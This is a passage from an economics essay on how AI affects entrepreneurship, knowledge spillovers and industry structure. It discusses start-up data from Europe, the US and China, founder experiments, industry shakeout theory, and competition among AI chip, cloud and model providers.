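A negative binomial regression, which allows the counts to vary more than a Poisson model does, gave similar results. Regions whose AI patents covered a wider mix of technologies also had more start-ups in AI-related industries. D'Alessandro and colleagues conclude that AI encouraged new firms in industries close to it, but not across the economy. The later journal version, *The KSTE + I approach and the advent of AI technologies* (D'Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli, 2026), reaches the same conclusion.

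This is mild evidence against AI as a general source of new firms in that period. The two estimates in the first row of the table are almost equal and differ mainly in precision. The 95% range is roughly 0.4% to 1.7% for AI-related industries and −0.2% to 2.2% for the others, so the effect could easily have been the same in both. The estimates for AI's share are further apart, but their ranges also overlap. The study found no firm evidence of a general effect, but it did not rule one out. Its data also end two years before the release of ChatGPT.

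It is also hard to tell whether AI knowledge caused the extra start-ups. D'Alessandro and his co-authors argue that their design is robust because the stock of knowledge built up over many years before the new firms appeared. But if a large company opens a laboratory in a region, both AI patents and start-ups may increase over the following years, even if the founders learned nothing from the patents. Two of the controls also fit badly with the theory that unused knowledge comes from universities and corporate laboratories, since neither the number of universities nor total research spending had a significant link with start-ups. The researchers suggest that large companies protect their research well and that universities differ a lot in quality. The result for universities may have a simpler explanation, which is that a region rarely gains or loses one, so the region effect absorbs most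 of their influence.

In *The Interplay Between AI and Technological Relatedness in Shaping Regional Innovation*, D’Alessandro, Santarelli and Vivarelli (2026) sorted patents from 1986 to 2021 into 670 technology classes and 302 regions. Regions with more AI knowledge patented more across technological fields and depended less on fields close to their existing expertise. AI knowledge may therefore spread between industries without producing many start-ups, if established firms use it. The patent counts can't confirm this, because they don't separate new firms from old ones.

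### What happened when AI professors left

AI is a good field for testing whether knowledge is tacit, because so much AI knowledge is available for free. If papers, open-source code and online courses were enough to start an AI company, students could do so just as well after their professors had left. Gofman and Jin (2022) examined whether this was true in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*.

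Gofman and Jin used LinkedIn profiles to find 211 AI professors at North American universities who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups, and about a third kept a university post. One professor moved in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of the professors. Gofman and Jin compared these departures with the careers of 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI start-ups.

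For each university and year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left over the previous six years. An increase of one standard deviation in the departures of tenured professors, about two percentage points a year, was associated with roughly 5% fewer AI founders among the graduates. That percentage is only a rough guide, because many universities had no AI founders in a given year and the regression therefore uses the logarithm of one plus the number of founders. The estimate is close to 5% only for universities with many founders. For a university that normally produces two AI founders every three years, it is about an eighth fewer.

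Start-ups also raised less money. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures of tenured faculty four to six years before graduation was associated with a 20% fall in early funding, equal to $1.66 million for the average AI start-up.

Several details suggest that the students had lost access to knowledge:

- The link was strongest for departures four to six years before graduation, when many of the students had not yet enrolled and so never met the professor.
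- It was concentrated among professors who worked on deep learning, the newest and most difficult part of the field at the time.
- It was clear for founders with master's degrees and doctorates, but not for those with only a bachelor's degree.
- Founders of other kinds of software and internet companies from the same universities were unaffected.

Gofman and Jin also checked other explanations. Good students might have avoided universities that had lost their AI professors, but the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall. A weak local economy could have hurt both the university and its graduates, but 87% of the founders set up their companies in another city. In the version published in 2024, Gofman and Jin still consider the loss of knowledge the most consistent explanation.

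These checks make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, because professors did not leave at random. An AI group that was already losing money, colleagues or ambition might have lost its professors first and produced fewer founders later. The comparison with other software founders wouldn't reveal this, since the decline would affect only AI. A stronger test would use departures unrelated to the state of the group, such as moves for family reasons.

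The study also doesn't measure the net effect on new firms. The 62 professors who founded companies were themselves taking knowledge from the university to the market, as the spillover theory describes. Their start-ups raised an average of $19.8 million in the first large funding round, about twice the average for founders with a bachelor's degree. Society may gain a few strong companies now but lose a larger number of student start-ups later.

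### Where AI knowledge comes from now

The original theory gives universities a central role, but companies now do much of the leading AI research. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States for two decades. The share who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Pay is an obvious reason. Earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million after inflation, while top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

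Researchers who moved permanently to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and applied for about six times as many patents. A patent makes an invention public but lets its owner stop others from using it. The institute expects that this shift from papers to patents could speed up commercial use and weaken spillovers. Most of the growth in moves came from young researchers who joined large, old firms, so the knowledge has also become more concentrated.

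But companies have a knowledge filter too, and their staff can leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Both cases resemble the engineer with the camera, except that the founders took general expertise rather than one particular idea. Staff moves are the best channel for tacit knowledge, because the person who knows what failed goes to the new firm. But they are slow, and only a few people have the experience.

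Companies can also spread a usable model by publishing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's design, the weights are enough to run it, so anyone with suitable computers can use and adapt the model. In January 2025, for instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems in steps, and a founder in Lisbon could download them as easily as one in Beijing.

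Published weights are therefore closer to a public good than most knowledge, but they contain little of the knowledge needed to build the next model. A start-up that wants to sort medical records can adapt an open model without learning how to train one from scratch, just as a mill owner can use a power loom without knowing how to build one. This should favour spillovers from AI to other industries, for which the European study found no solid evidence.

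Users of open weights still need absorptive capacity. *Enhancing knowledge spillover of innovation through artificial intelligence* (D'Amico, Belitski and colleagues, 2025) studied 14,143 British firms between 2004 and 2020 and found that adopting AI could improve a firm's innovation if it complemented the firm's own research spending. Most of that period came before today's language models, which people can use with much less training, so the need for in-house research may have fallen.

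Distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities even when its owner keeps the weights secret. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek used its own R1 this way to train six smaller models, starting from open models released by Alibaba and Meta. The use of Alibaba's and Meta's models was a spillover to DeepSeek, but the use of R1 was not, because DeepSeek had paid for R1 itself.

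Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, becomes a spillover when a rival does it. The rival pays for the answers, which cost far less than the research behind them. In early 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Such accusations are difficult to settle from outside, because many web pages now contain chatbot answers, and a developer can train on these without meaning to copy anyone. Companies can forbid distillation in their terms of use, but they can't sell access to a model without showing customers its answers.

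Distillation mainly helps firms that already know how to train models, so it is a spillover within the AI industry. Training on a leading model's answers can quickly narrow the leader's advantage, but those answers don't show how the leader built the model or what it will try next. A study like the one of European regions would miss most of these spillovers because it locates knowledge by the inventors' addresses on patents, and a start-up that adapts an open model may be thousands of kilometres from the people who trained it.

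## What do entrepreneurs find out by starting firms, and does AI make it cheaper?

A founder may have all the technical knowledge a product needs and still not know whether anyone will buy it. In 1999 Google was a start-up with two student founders in a market that already had Yahoo! and AltaVista. Some investors turned it down, but two venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies, invested $12.5 million each. One of those stakes was worth over $4 billion by 2005. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, use the case to argue that people start firms to find out which technology, product or business model will succeed, because nobody can work it out in advance.

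Professional investors are not much better at guessing which start-ups will succeed. One successful venture capital firm let Kerr and colleagues see the scores its partners had given to start-ups when they first invested. The correlation between these scores and eventual returns was only 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The scores cover only start-ups that the firm chose to fund, so its partners may be good at rejecting hopeless ones. Among American start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55% lost money for their investors, while 6% produced about half of the total return.

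The Swedish economist Gunnar Eliasson applied this idea to whole economies. He described an "experimentally organised economy", in which there are far more possible products and methods than any firm, bank or government could survey. Each firm acts on a guess and finds out in the market whether it was wrong. Eliasson therefore treated business failure as a normal part of learning. He thought an economy could go wrong by continuing failing projects for too long or by rejecting projects that would have succeeded. The second error is harder to notice, because a firm that never opened leaves no record.

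People outside a firm can also learn from its failure. Kerr and colleagues describe how investors in biofuel and solar start-ups discovered that these firms had to build large plants before anyone could tell whether the technology would be profitable. Most venture investors then avoided such firms. Founders can't charge later investors for this knowledge spillover, so a market may run fewer trials than would be useful. Outsiders may also draw the wrong lesson, since they often can't tell whether a product failed because it was too early, too expensive or badly sold.

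### What a trial is worth

Suppose a venture costs €10 million and has a 5% chance of returning €150 million. On average it loses money:

0.05 × 150 − 10 = −2.5

Now suppose the founder can run a trial first, such as testing a prototype with a few customers. The trial gives a good signal one time in ten, and half of the ventures with a good signal succeed. The overall chance of success is still 5%, but the founder now spends the €10 million only after a good signal. Before the cost of the trial, this plan is worth

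0.1 × (0.5 × 150 − 10) = 6.5

If the cost of a trial falls from €7 million to €1 million, an idea that nobody should fund becomes a good one, even though the idea and its odds are the same. Running the cheaper trial leaves an average gain of €5.5 million. The example follows a smaller one by Kerr and colleagues, in which a $110 project becomes worth pursuing if a test costs less than $89.

Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody knows that the chance is 5%. The calculation shows why trials are useful, but a real founder can't use it to decide how much to pay for one.

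AI could change this calculation by making the trial cheaper, for instance by writing the code for a prototype, or by making the venture itself cheaper. If the venture cost €7 million instead of €10 million, it would gain €0.5 million on average even without a trial. But the founder may also learn less from a cheap trial. If the trial gives a good signal half the time and only a tenth of those ventures succeed, the trial is worth 0.5 × (0.1 × 150 − 10), or €2.5 million. When AI writes an app in a weekend, the founder learns that the app can be built, which was often not in doubt, but not whether customers will pay for it.

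### Are people starting more firms?

Americans filed a monthly average of 292,344 applications to start businesses in 2018 and 2019, and 495,666 from January 2025 to October 2026, according to Duprey (2026), *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*. Most of the increase came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although Duprey considers AI the most likely reason for it. *Business Applications*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 5.4 million applications for 2021 and 5.6 million for 2025, a difference of only 4%.

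AI may have more to do with the latest increase. Business applications exceeded 500,000 in every month from April to October 2026 and peaked at 575,501 in July. The trading firm Citadel Securities found that applications had grown most in the industries most exposed to AI, as PYMNTS reported in *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). This is only a correlation. The 24% in the headline is also measured from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and 2022 was the weakest year for applications between 2021 and 2025.

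A business application is a request for a federal tax number, and some applicants never open for business, while others work alone for years. Of the 501,609 applications in October 2026, 34,131 came from people who planned to pay wages. *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the Census Bureau's projection that 27,867 of all the applications, or about one in eighteen, would lead to a business with employees within a year. The Census Bureau's release for April 2026 had actual counts of new employers only up to the end of 2023 (Census Bureau, 2026), so the official figures can't yet show whether people who apply in the age of AI go on to hire anyone.

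Economists have tried to isolate the effect of AI by comparing places or markets where founders could make more or less use of it. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, did this for high-growth US start-ups. They treated each industry in each state as a market and measured its exposure to generative AI by estimating how many of its work tasks the technology could do. After ChatGPT came out, the more exposed markets gained 6% more start-ups. Venture capital firms that had specialised in these markets made 7% more investments, but their average initial investment was 12% smaller. This fits the trial example, in which investors make many small bets when trials get cheaper. However, some exposed markets, such as software, also offered founders new AI products to sell, so part of the increase may come from new demand rather than lower costs.

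### The Chinese registration data

The most detailed evidence on new firms comes from Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*. They used records of 12.8 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024, and divided the country into 166,156 cells of about 5 square kilometres each. In 6% of the cells, somebody had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that people there had the skills to make good use of generative AI. They then compared cells within the same city before and after the release of ChatGPT:

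effect = change in new firms in AI cells − change in new firms in other cells

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affects a whole city equally, such as a local recession. The results are in new firms per cell per quarter:

| Type of new firm | Extra firms in AI cells |
|---|---|
| All | +5.0 |
| Small (registered capital under 1 million yuan) | +7.7 |
| Large | −3.1 |
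| Retail | +1.6 |
| Business services | +1.0 |
| Work related to building AI | +0.8 |
| Work related to applying AI | +3.3 |

Five extra firms per cell per quarter add up to about 410,000 over two years, or 6% of all new firms in China. Construction and manufacturing showed little effect or a negative one, which makes sense if AI mainly makes it cheaper to test products that don't need a factory.

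First-time founders gained the most. Among founders of small firms, the share who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by 2.5 percentage points in AI cells. New firms there also had 1.4% fewer shareholders and 0.8% fewer executives. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI replaces some of the experience, money and management that founders used to need. But the fall in executives is far too small to mean that AI typically replaces a co-founder. It amounts to fewer than two people for every hundred new firms.

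A bigger problem is that China gave up its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. The reopening would have helped shops, restaurants and entertainment, which are among the industries where new firms increased in AI cells. Comparing cells within a city doesn't fully remove this effect, because AI patents tend to come from busy districts and the study measures growth in the number of new firms instead of percentage growth. If the number of new firms rises by half everywhere, a district that used to get 20 new firms gets 10 more, and one that used to get 2 gets 1 more. The method would then show an effect of nine firms even if AI had no effect.

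The shift from large to small firms may have another cause. A revised company law that took effect in July 2024 requires shareholders to pay in their registered capital within five years. This gave founders a reason to register less capital, which is how Cai and colleagues measure firm size.

Cai and colleagues tested other explanations. Cells with many patents outside AI had almost no increase, which is hard to explain if innovative districts were simply recovering faster. When they compared each AI cell only with the five nearest cells without AI patents, the effect was still 4.3 firms. But it fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 when they limited the influence of extreme values, so a few very busy cells account for a good part of it. They also sorted cells by how many firms people had started there before 2019, after removing the part linked to AI patents. Small firms still increased by 1.2 per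 cell in the more active group. They stress that this is far below 7.7, but the more active group can contain up to half of all cells, so a lower average was likely anyway.

It is plausible that generative AI led more people in China to start small firms. The figure of 6% is much less certain.

### Do founders do better with AI?

Registrations show only that somebody tried to start a firm. To find out whether AI improves a business, researchers can give it to some owners at random and compare them with the rest. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide.

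The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have followed different parts of it. A shop owner with few customers might be advised to lower prices, find a new supplier or stay open longer, and any of these could help one shop and ruin another. AI makes such suggestions almost free, but the owner still has to judge which to try. This counts against the idea that AI can replace experience, although these were existing businesses and GPT-4 is now an old model.

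A newer experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups had better results. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether founders know where to use AI. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the start-ups in the ten-week programme received AI models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended general workshops on entrepreneurship.

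The founders who studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. They earned 1.9 times as much revenue and wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but their demand for workers did not change. One start-up went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers without hiring technical staff. Its founders learned within ten weeks that some people would pay.

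The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of start-ups, so most founders should not expect their sales to double. The experiment also doesn't measure what AI adds, because both groups had it. *The Mapping Problem*, on the blog thinkingaides, quotes the working paper as relying mainly on weekly progress reports from the founders, who may have been optimistic about their own firms.

Gupta and colleagues found gains among existing start-ups too. Those more exposed to generative AI were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to raise venture capital. The study compared start-ups by the kind of work their staff did, without assigning AI at random, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, but it covers 94,789 firms and follows them through 2025. Founders who could code or had studied computer science cut their staff the most, which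 suggests that technical knowledge still helps founders get work done with AI.

### New firms, new products and survival

These findings don't show that AI has increased the number of innovative firms. Retail had the largest increase of any industry in the Chinese data, and most new shops are not innovations in Schumpeter's sense. Patents would be a better sign of novelty, but the European study that counted start-ups with patents stopped in 2020.

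Survival is also hard to judge so soon, but an earlier technology gives some reason for concern. Amazon Web Services let start-ups rent computing power instead of buying servers, and investors responded by funding more of them. According to research that Gupta and colleagues cite, this weakened the start-ups' long-term performance. Gupta and colleagues expect generative AI to turn out better because it also lowers a firm's running costs, and they point to the higher sales and funding in their own data. But the start-ups in that part of their study were all founded between 2018 and 2021, before AI made it cheaper to start a firm. Firms that exist only because of AI may be weaker.

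Cheap trials can produce more successes along with a much lower success rate, so a higher failure rate would not necessarily be a bad sign. In the trial example, a venture with a good signal is worth €65 million on average. If an idea has a one-in-fifty chance of giving a good signal, testing it is worth €1.3 million on average, which justifies a trial that costs €1 million. Half of the ventures with a good signal still fail, so only one such idea in a hundred succeeds. Cheap trials become wasteful when people keep spending money after a bad signal, or when nobody learns anything from them.

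Crowding is a more serious objection. If three firms share the €150 million market equally, each can hope for €50 million, and the trial is worth 0.1 × (0.5 × 50 − 10), or €1.5 million. With five firms it is worth €0.5 million, so even the cheap trial no longer pays. Imitators can have the same effect if AI lets them copy an app within days of its launch. Buyers gain from the lower prices, as they did with the power loom, but only if somebody has a reason to test the idea first.

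The higher sales of exposed start-ups suggest that crowding had not eliminated their gains by 2025. The experiment with 515 start-ups is weaker evidence on this, because the founders who studied the cases had an advantage over competitors who hadn't. If every firm learned the same methods, some of that advantage would disappear.

AI could also lead founders to similar ideas, because so many of them ask the same few models. Suppose ten founders each test a different idea, and each idea has an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all test the same idea, and it works for all of them or none, the chance is 5%. The Kenyan trial provides some evidence against this concern, since owners who received similar advice used it differently. But the trial measured revenue and profit, not whether the businesses became more alike. Registration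 data don't measure similarity either, because ten copies of one app add as many firms as ten different apps.

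## Why do young industries have many firms and old ones few, and where does AI stand?

In 1909 about 270 companies made cars in the United States. By 1941 only nine did, although yearly output had grown roughly thirtyfold. Economists call such a fall in the number of firms a shakeout. *Creative Destruction in Industries* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2007) points out that output generally keeps rising during a shakeout.

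Rajshree Agarwal, Mahka Moeen and Sonali Shah call the period before an industry's first sale "incubation". It begins with a scientific discovery, an unmet need among users, or a large public mission. For general language models, incubation lasted from at least 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that most of these models use, to 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

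Agarwal and Gort (1996) divide the years after the first sale into five stages, according to how fast the number of firms changes:

1. A few firms sell the product.
2. Many firms enter.
3. Entry and exit roughly balance.
4. More firms leave than enter, which is the shakeout.
5. The number of firms settles at a low level.

### Klepper's explanation

The American economist Steven Klepper explained shakeouts by the advantage that large firms have in research. Saving one dollar per unit is worth $1 million to a firm that sells a million units and $10,000 to a firm that sells ten thousand, yet the research costs both the same. The large firm therefore does more research. *Entry, Exit, Growth, and Innovation over the Product Life Cycle* (Klepper, 1996) puts this advantage at the core of its model of why entry stops.

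For a firm that sells *Q* units and spends *r* dollars on cheaper production methods,

gain = *Q* × saving per unit − *r*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending *r* dollars on research saves 0.002 × √*r* dollars per unit, so that each extra dollar helps less than the one before. A firm that sells *Q* units does best by spending *r* = (0.001 × *Q*)². With a million sales, it spends $1 million and saves $2 per unit, while a firm with ten thousand sales spends $100 and saves two cents. Even if both start with the same production costs, the small firm's are soon nearly $2 per unit higher.

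Klepper assumes that fast growth is expensive, so early entrants tend to stay larger than later ones. He also assumes that firms profit from a better method mainly by using it themselves, not by selling it to others. Newcomers differ in their talent for inventing new product features, and for a while the most talented can still enter. As large firms cut their costs, the price falls and a newcomer needs more and more talent to make a profit. Eventually no newcomer has enough and entry stops, while the smallest and least capable firms continue to leave. The survivors put more of their effort into production methods, and buyers see fewer versions of the product.

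### Rival explanations and exceptions

James Utterback and William Abernathy attribute the shakeout to the emergence of a dominant design. Early car buyers could choose between steam, electric and petrol engines, and no maker knew which would win. Once buyers settle on one design, firms compete to make it cheaply, and those that fail to do so leave the industry. In this account the shakeout should follow the choice of a design, which Klepper's explanation doesn't require.

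A single invention may also be enough to force many firms out of an industry. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the great shakeout among American tyre makers in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, a rubber-mixing machine invented in 1916. Firms that failed to use the new technology had to leave the industry.

Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, compared three such theories with the records of American makers of cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, none of the theories fully matched the evidence. Work on production methods grew for many years in cars and tyres, as Klepper's model predicts, but in televisions and penicillin it peaked at the start and then declined. They concluded that research did give large firms a growing advantage, though in product innovation as well as in production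 methods. Klepper was evaluating his own theory, but the results also correct it.

Some industries had no shakeout for decades. In Klepper's slides *What Do We Know about Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries?*, lasers are the "exception that proves the rule". A surgeon's laser is no use for cutting steel, so American laser makers sold to many separate small markets. A large firm in one market had no advantage in the others. The number of producers rose for many years and fell sharply only after one type of laser had improved enough to replace several others.

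Another of Klepper's assumptions does not hold in petrochemicals. After the Second World War, specialised engineering companies designed chemical plants for anyone who would pay. A newcomer could buy the latest production method without inventing it, so size mattered less.

### IBM in a simulated industry

Klepper's model leaves out sudden changes in the core technology, which can ruin established firms. To study such changes, the economists Franco Malerba, Richard Nelson, Luigi Orsenigo and Sidney Winter built a "history-friendly" model, a simulation that tries to reproduce the recorded history of one industry. Malerba, Nelson and colleagues (2001) admit in *History-Friendly models* that earlier evolutionary models had reproduced general patterns so easily that the success may have proved little. They modeled the computer industry, where IBM dominated mainframes and kept that position when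 microprocessors replaced older components, but won only a modest share of the personal computer market.

The simulation has two groups of buyers. Large organisations want performance and buy mainframes, while individuals want a low price and may buy personal computers. Firms start with a random research budget and a random mix of work on performance and price. Some run out of money before they have anything to sell. The chance that a buyer picks computer *i* is

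*P* = *c*₀ × *M*^*c*₁ × (*m* + *d*₁)^*c*₂ × (*A* + *d*₂)^*c*₃

where *M* is the computer's merit, *m* its maker's market share and *A* its maker's advertising. The small constants *d*₁ and *d*₂ give newcomers some chance, and *c*₀ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponent *c*₂ sets how strongly buyers stick with the market leader.

Suppose a newcomer's computer has twice the merit of the leader's, the leader has 90% of the market, and both advertise equally. With *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 1 and *d*₁ = 0.1, the newcomer scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the leader 1 × 1.0 = 1, so the newcomer wins 17% of buyers. If market share didn't matter (*c*₂ = 0), it would win 67%.

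The modellers set the date when microprocessors become available, and new firms start to use them first. An established firm becomes more likely to notice the new technology as microprocessor computers improve and as its own designs approach the limits of the old components. To switch, it must spend money and lose most of its experience, but it keeps its large research budget. It can then open a personal computer division, which starts near the average quality of existing personal computers and can spend part of the parent's money.

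Malerba and colleagues reproduced IBM's history with strong customer loyalty in mainframes and weak loyalty in personal computers, where several makers' machines ran the same software. They then changed the conditions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker loyalty in mainframes | Mainframe market much less concentrated |
| Microprocessors arrive earlier | The leading mainframe firm wins no significant share of personal computers |
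| Research budgets and advertising matter more, experience less | Its share of personal computers changes only slightly |
| The same, plus cheaper entry and more money from the parent | It dominates personal computers too |

As with Saviotti and Pyka's life cycle, the match with history proves little. The altered runs are more useful because they show which assumptions the result depends on. In this model, a rich incumbent can survive a new core technology if its customers are slow to leave and it switches in time. It has much more trouble in a new market where buyers have no loyalty to it.

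### Chips and cloud computing

AI chips resemble mainframes in this respect. Nvidia sold $51 billion of data-centre products in the three months to October 2025, and it kept about 73 cents of every dollar of its revenue after direct production costs. Competition had not pushed prices close to cost. Programmers have written AI software for Nvidia's chips for well over a decade, and moving it to other chips takes work, which discourages customers from switching.

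The strongest challengers are Nvidia's customers. Google and Amazon design chips for their data centres, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's. Start-ups have a harder time, because designing an advanced chip can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the first sale. Cerebras reached a valuation of $8.1 billion in September 2025. Three months later another start-up, Groq, licensed its technology to Nvidia. Groq stayed in business, but several of its senior people, including its founder, went to work for Nvidia.

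Cloud computing is also concentrated. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Matching them would be very expensive. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) cites plans by the four largest American cloud companies to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026.

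Yet a firm can sell AI computing without owning a large cloud. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted the companies that run models for paying customers there. The count rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. It includes every company ever seen on OpenRouter, so it shows entry but not exit.

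Most of the newcomers run models with open weights, which anyone with enough computing power can offer, much as chemical firms could buy a finished plant design. At least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available open models. Sellers of open models changed prices about three times as often as sellers of closed models, whose weights stay secret. Some charged far more than others for the same open model, partly because they ran it faster.

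### General models

The number of companies with a model on OpenRouter nearly doubled during 2025, from 43 to 85. But 75 of the 85 released open models. Entry stopped among companies with closed models, the most expensive part of the market, and their number stayed at ten from April onwards.

Klepper's mechanism fits AI well. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. If research cuts the cost of running a model by ten cents per million tokens, a developer that handles 100 trillion tokens a week saves $10 million a week, while one that handles a trillion saves $100,000. Training a model also costs the same however many people use it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a leading model that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train must earn at a rate of roughly $300 million to $3 billion a year within a month of its launch to cover that cost.

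A leading model version has to earn quickly because its advantage doesn't last. Zhang and colleagues followed every model version on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A version doesn't change or wear out after its release, but it loses value as buyers get better alternatives. A leading version typically lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Developers kept offering versions for a median of 16 months, long after most of their value had gone.

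A simple formula comes close to this rate:

yearly loss = *θ* × (1 − *s*) × *g*

Here *θ* is how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the version's own market share and *g* is the yearly growth of the best available capability. With the estimates *θ* = 2.74, *s* = 0.016 and *g* = 1.03, the loss is 2.78 on a logarithmic scale, which leaves e^−2.78, or about 6%, of the original share. A separate calculation from sales, which uses neither *θ* nor *g*, gave a loss to other products of 2.56, which leaves about 8%.

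The speed depends on what people use the model for:

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Weeks for a leading version to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 |
| Technology | 22% | 14 |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 |
| Translation | 1% | No decline found |

Programmers notice when a better model solves a problem the old one couldn't, whereas a translation that was good enough last year is usually still good enough. Since programming makes up half the traffic, the overall rate mostly reflects programmers. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of text, while large companies with their own contracts probably take longer.

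Prices also fell quickly, mainly because new versions offered more for the money. The price of a given level of capability dropped by about 71% a year, while developers rarely cut the price of a closed model already on sale. Demirer and colleagues report a far steeper fall, about a thousandfold in two years for models as good as GPT-4, but they tracked the cheapest model at each level, whereas the 71% figure is weighted towards the models people use most. Open models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Buyers evidently pay for something the tests don't measure, such as reliability or customer support.

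### Do customers leave, or do new ones go elsewhere?

Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the share a model version loses to newer models from rival companies. This seems to contradict the finding, described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, that most of the demand for a new model doesn't come from rivals' existing users. In Demirer and colleagues' data, new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older ones.

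In a fast-growing market, a model can lose most of its share while its revenue barely falls. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Among versions still on sale a year later, the median had lost about nine tenths of its share, but its revenue had fallen by only 8%. A rival can gain share by winning new business while the old model's customers stay. But versions also lost share within individual applications, whose makers were moving their work to newer models.

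The figure of four fifths is also uncertain. It depends on assuming that the appeal of versions more than 26 weeks old stays constant, apart from what competitors do. When Zhang and colleagues used versions at least a year old instead, the rivals' share of the loss fell to 53%. When they allowed a company's own versions to be closer substitutes for one another, its newer versions accounted for about a third of the loss.

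AI companies last much longer than their models. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and a month later the older model had only about a quarter of that share, but Anthropic kept its place in the market. They estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks more slowly, by roughly 40% to 50% a year, because data, methods and staff carry over from one model to the next. An old model is soon nearly worthless, while the ability to build the next one holds its value longer, and schedules that write off all development spending at one rate don't reflect this difference.

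The order of the leading companies still changes. Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023, each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. Payments by American businesses have shifted too. Anthropic's share of paying AI customers rose from 16.7% to 30.6% in one quarter, while OpenAI's slipped from 36.8% to 35.2%, according to Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). By July Anthropic was ahead, and 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, according to Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026). Ramp's data cover only the businesses whose payments it handles.

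Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic counts all of its sales through partners, so the gap may be smaller than it looks if OpenAI's figure leaves out some of its own. Neither company made an operating profit. Anthropic lost $567 million, and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted measure. Very few firms could afford to join them, but their revenue has not yet secured the leaders' positions.

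### Applications

An application company can start without training a model because it builds its product on another company's. It also benefits when developers compete to improve their models. Zhang and colleagues studied 277 applications and found that a new leading version became one of an application's ten most-used models a median of one week after it appeared on OpenRouter. An application can keep its customers while it changes suppliers, so the developer's model is a shorter-lived product than the application.

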